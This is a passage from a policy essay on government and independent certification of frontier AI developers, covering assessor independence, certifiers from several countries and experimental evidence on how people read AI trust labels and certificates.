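The Federation would remedy the NSA's double role by having federally funded research and development centres assess the models. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings, expert staff and experience of working with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

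The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks both would be manageable because the centres it names already work under Defense Department contracts.

Those contracts make the centres independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A centre that depends on the Pentagon for its income may hesitate to contradict it, as a private auditor hesitates to fail its largest client. This remedy would do a good deal to prevent mistakes and capture by industry, but it would help much less in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, where the Pentagon itself was the interested party.

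Centres that work for another department would be somewhat more independent, but the President can give orders to all the departments. After his post about Anthropic, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent the company stop-work orders, although the agency had no part in the contract dispute.

Requiring the assessor to publish its conclusion before the agency decides, or to file it with Congress when the details are secret, would help more. Officials could still overrule the assessor, but they could not hide that they had. Buyers could then give the most weight to marks on which the assessor and the agency agreed, and ask for an explanation when they disagreed.

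### Certifiers from several countries

A buyer could also compare several governments' opinions, since one country's national champion is a foreign competitor in another. Aviation regulators have shown that this can work. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. China was developing a competing airliner and Europe is home to Airbus, so both stood to gain from Boeing's trouble, but they were right to ground the aircraft.

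Opinions biased in opposite directions are very informative when they agree. Suppose half of developers are careful. A developer's home government approves 99% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones, while a rival government approves only 30% of careful developers and 1% of careless ones. If the two governments judge independently, a developer that both approve is 98% likely to be careful, and one that both refuse is only 2% likely to be. But in about 70% of cases, the home government approves and the rival refuses. The developer is then still 50% likely to be careful, so the buyer has learned nothing.

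Countries with little at stake would be more useful certifiers. Suppose three neutral certifiers each approve 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. Approval by one of them raises a buyer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 80%, and approval by at least two of the three raises it to 90%. The 90% figure assumes that the certifiers make mistakes independently. If all three read the same documents from the developer and run the same tests, three marks are little more informative than one.

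The countries with the least at stake may also have the least access to developers' models and records. A developer's home government can compel it to open its records, and a market as large as the European Union can make access a condition of selling there, but a small country can do neither. The home government could insist on testing new models first, or keep foreign testers away from them on security grounds. A foreign certifier might then have only a few days to test a model, or have to rely on the home government's results, which could be biased.

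Small countries may also want investment from the companies they judge. If a mark from any one country were enough, developers could apply to the most lenient, much as PIP could choose who approved its breast implants. A joint scheme could prevent this by requiring approval from two countries and choosing one of them at random. It would also have to guarantee both countries' examiners the same access to the model, and the developer's home government would have to agree to that.

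## How do people respond to marks and disclosures on AI?

To use marks from several countries, a buyer has to notice them, know what each one certifies, and adjust her beliefs by about the right amount. Researchers have begun to test whether people can do this with AI systems, mostly using labels invented for the studies.

### A market for lemons with AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* applied Akerlof's idea to AI in an online experiment with 330 people. Each participant faced 30 decisions: ten on whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and participants learned immediately whether each answer was right.

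Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The lemons with high scores had done well on a test but had poor training data, so they failed in use. A last group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of the training data, so it could identify every lemon.

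A good system was three times as likely as a lemon to have a high score, so the score was as informative as the strict test in the earlier examples. From previous studies, the researchers assumed that people would get about 55% of the decisions right on their own. The table shows how often a system would be right if participants picked one at random from the systems that looked best. Using the AI made sense when this figure was above 55%.

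| Lemons among the ten systems | Only names shown | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Participants handed over fewer decisions when there were more lemons, but they adjusted much too little. With or without accuracy scores, they handed over about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six, and 33% when there were nine. They should have handed over nearly all decisions with three lemons and almost none with nine. They also guessed that there were too many lemons when lemons were rare and too few when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped.

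Showing people the accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often they used the AI, but it helped them choose better systems. With three lemons, people who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or 1.2 more right answers. With six lemons, the gain was 24 coins, about enough to offset the doubling in lemons. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily be chance.

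Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions. But people who could see which system was right 90% of the time used it for only 58% of decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment. The researchers suggested that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't show which.

A government that hopes a mark will increase the use of AI may therefore be disappointed, even if the mark steers people towards better systems. The experiment's conditions also favoured the label. The scores were honest, a low score always meant a lemon, and participants knew that a third of lemons would score well. People who see an AI developer's certificate are seldom told what share of careless companies would pass.

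### Do certificates make people trust AI?

Several studies have found that certification labels increase trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 302 people and found that labels made them more willing to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) found that a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it.

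More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In a 2026 experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, according to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect*. Before using the system, people who saw a certificate trusted it more than those who didn't (an average rating of 3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, people's trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. When it performed badly, it fell further short of their expectations if it was certified, and this reduced their trust.

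Experience therefore corrected the first impression the certificate made within a single session. It can't correct impressions about the risk of a rare disaster, so the extra trust and lower vigilance could last for years.

### Whom do people want as the certifier?

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) varied the certifier in an experiment with 404 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read that one kind of body would check AI systems against international standards, then rated how much they approved of that body certifying eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing, reading medical scans and pricing mortgages.

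| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government's lead over the commercial certifier and the company itself was statistically significant, but its lead over the non-governmental organisation was not. The lead was modest, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and appeared only for uses in health and public safety. For social and financial decisions, participants had no clear preference.

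Blösser and Weihrauch chose the United Kingdom partly because its people had the lowest trust in their government in Europe. People can evidently distrust their government in general and still prefer it to a company as a judge of AI. Where participants placed themselves on a scale from Conservative to Labour made no significant difference to their approval. This result may not hold in the United States, where the president has publicly attacked a leading developer for its politics.

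Many Americans do not trust companies with AI either. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked whether companies would act responsibly when building and using AI. Among the American public, 59% had little or no confidence that they would, and so did 55% of the experts surveyed.

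The most worrying result in the British experiment is that the two least popular options, a company certifying itself and an outside firm certifying it, received about the same approval, although participants had read an explanation of the process. Blösser and Weihrauch thought many had not understood the difference. If so, many people would also miss the difference between a European CE mark that a provider awarded itself and one that a notified body had checked.

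Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of them software developers or other technical staff, for *Bridging the Communication Gap*. The interviewees saw a prototype label that looked like the energy label on a washing machine and graded an image-recognition model on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. Many wanted a central, official or independent authority to issue such labels, but they struggled to say who that should be. One said that a university's stamp would make a label more trustworthy.

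Nearly half of the 16 interviewees worried that a certifier might not be objective. One thought authorities could be "bribed", and another recalled people cheating with organic food labels. Some preferred open access to the labelling software, so that anyone could repeat the assessment, and one would rather test the models himself. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of AI labels, so they were probably keener on labels than most people, which makes their doubts more telling.

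### Reading a narrow test as general approval

On the label Fischer and colleagues used, "robustness" meant that the model still worked when someone deliberately altered its input. One interviewee, an engineer at an IT company, took it to mean that the model "hallucinates very little". He read a narrow technical result as the assurance he cared about, and he could not have learned from the label that he was wrong. Another interviewee responded better by asking what the colour green meant for him.

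Buyers can make the same mistake with government tests of frontier models. Raconteur, a British business publication, warned that buyers might be reassured by the UK AI Security Institute's testing, although the institute doesn't assess how a model will affect a particular organisation. The institute's new name also signals a focus on security rather than issues such as algorithmic bias. A company that wants to screen job applicants fairly therefore learns nothing relevant from the institute's attempts to break a model's safeguards.

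Even this warning overstates what the institute does. Raconteur wrote that the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp, but the institute declines to call any system safe. If a publication that advises buyers can make this mistake in an article about the limits of government testing, customers who see only a logo will make it too.

People may not know whether they have seen a mark before. In a British survey by the certification company Amtivo, 37% of men and 27% of women claimed to be familiar with a mark that Amtivo had made up. Those most confident that they could spot a fake were over three times as likely to claim this, according to Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*. Amtivo has an interest in the subject because it sells certification, but the result suggests that a developer could gain some trust from an official-looking badge it designed itself.

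### Ignoring a mark because of who issued it

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss accurate information because they distrust its source. In a pre-registered online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Similarly, in an experiment with 180 people on AI in job interviews, *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* found that the effect of certification on how fair the process seemed depended heavily on whether people trusted the label.

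For example, this could mislead a buyer who reads about CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. If she knows that CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, she might ignore its finding that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, even though outsiders can check that finding.

Buyers lose the most from ignoring a biased certifier when it decides against its bias. If a certifier is eager to approve, a buyer who ignores everything it says loses little by ignoring its approvals, but she also misses the strong warning in a refusal.

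Distrust is more reasonable when nobody outside the government can check the result, as with the NSA's classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". The buyer then has only the issuer's word, so her best evidence is her opinion of the issuer.

### Experts with a report, the public with a badge

A bank with its own testing team may use a mark differently from a parent choosing a homework helper. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users saw certification as a clear reason to trust a system, while the experts wanted to know how robust the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, and only one lay user supported private companies as certifiers.

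The two groups also disagreed about how often to repeat the checks. The experts wanted a new check when the system changed, while the lay users preferred an annual one. The experts are right about frontier models, because a developer may change its model every week, and the public would still be relying on an annual check long after the evidence was out of date.

Publishing a detailed report won't fix the public's misunderstandings, because hardly anyone will read it. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (American Marketing Association, 2026) describes an online marketplace where fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the detailed ratings behind a seller's badge. The marketplace got better results when it put more relevant information in the badge itself. A mark for an AI model should likewise show its most important limits, such as the danger the examiner tested for, the model version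 it covers and when it expires. For example, a mark that reads "tested for help with biological weapons" is harder to misread than one that reads "government tested".

Expert buyers may also be rarer than their job titles suggest. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27% felt their own firm had expertise on the subject, and only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Many professional investors would therefore probably read a safety certificate much as the public does.

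The few buyers who can read a report still protect other people. If a hospital's specialists find that an examiner never tested the version on sale, they can refuse to buy it, and their patients benefit even if they have never heard of the certificate. A full report is therefore worth publishing even if only a hundred people read it, as long as they include the people who buy for hospitals, banks and governments.

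### Marks for frontier developers

None of these experiments tested a government's mark on a frontier developer. Most asked people about simulated or imaginary systems they had no prior opinion of. Hundreds of millions of people already use the leading chatbots, and a mark may do little to change the mind of someone who has relied on a chatbot every day for a year. Blösser and Weihrauch did vary the certifier, but they measured whether people approved of it, not whether its certificate would change what people bought.

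The closest thing to real evidence of how people respond to an official mark on an AI developer is the alarm among Anthropic's business customers after the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk. The customers clearly noticed the mark, but fear for their own government contracts could explain their alarm just as well as doubts about Claude could.

A better test would show purchasing managers the same developer with a government certificate, an independent laboratory's certificate or no certificate. Researchers would then ask them whether they would buy and what they thought the examiner had checked. Some of the certificates should be undeserved, so that the researchers can learn whether buyers recognize when a mark shouldn't persuade them, as well as whether a government's mark does persuade them.
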